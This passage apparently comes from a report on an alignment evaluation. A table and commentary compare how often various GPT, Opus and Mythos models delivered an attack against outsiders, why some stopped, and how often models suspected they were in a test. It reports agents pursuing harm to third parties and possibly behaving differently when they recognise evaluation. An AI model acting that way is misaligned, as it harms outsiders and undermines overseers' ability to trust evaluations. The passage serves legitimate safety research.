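| GPT-6 Astra | 32% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 4.8 | 8% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 5 | 1% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 5.5 | 0% | Out of scope or harmful |
| GPT-5.5 | 0% | Practical obstacles |

The last column changes how we should read the others. GPT-5.5 never delivered an attack, mostly because it expected the attack to be difficult, so a more capable model with the same motives might not have stopped. When Mythos 5 stopped, it was usually because of an obstacle, so its 60% doesn't mean that its aims varied from run to run. The rates for the three OpenAI models rose from 0% to 7% to 32% as the models became more capable. This fits the prediction that training on harder tasks produces more determined agents. However, GPT-6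 Astra stated in 89% of runs that the results it was seeing were fabricated, so it may have behaved differently than it would with real people.

For Anthropic's models, the rate fell instead, from 60% for Mythos 5 to 1% or less for its successors. Better training may have given the newer models more regard for outsiders. But they also considered whether they were in an alignment test much more often than Mythos 5, which did so in only 2% of runs. Järviniemi and colleagues could not tell whether the newer models had become better behaved or better at recognising a test.
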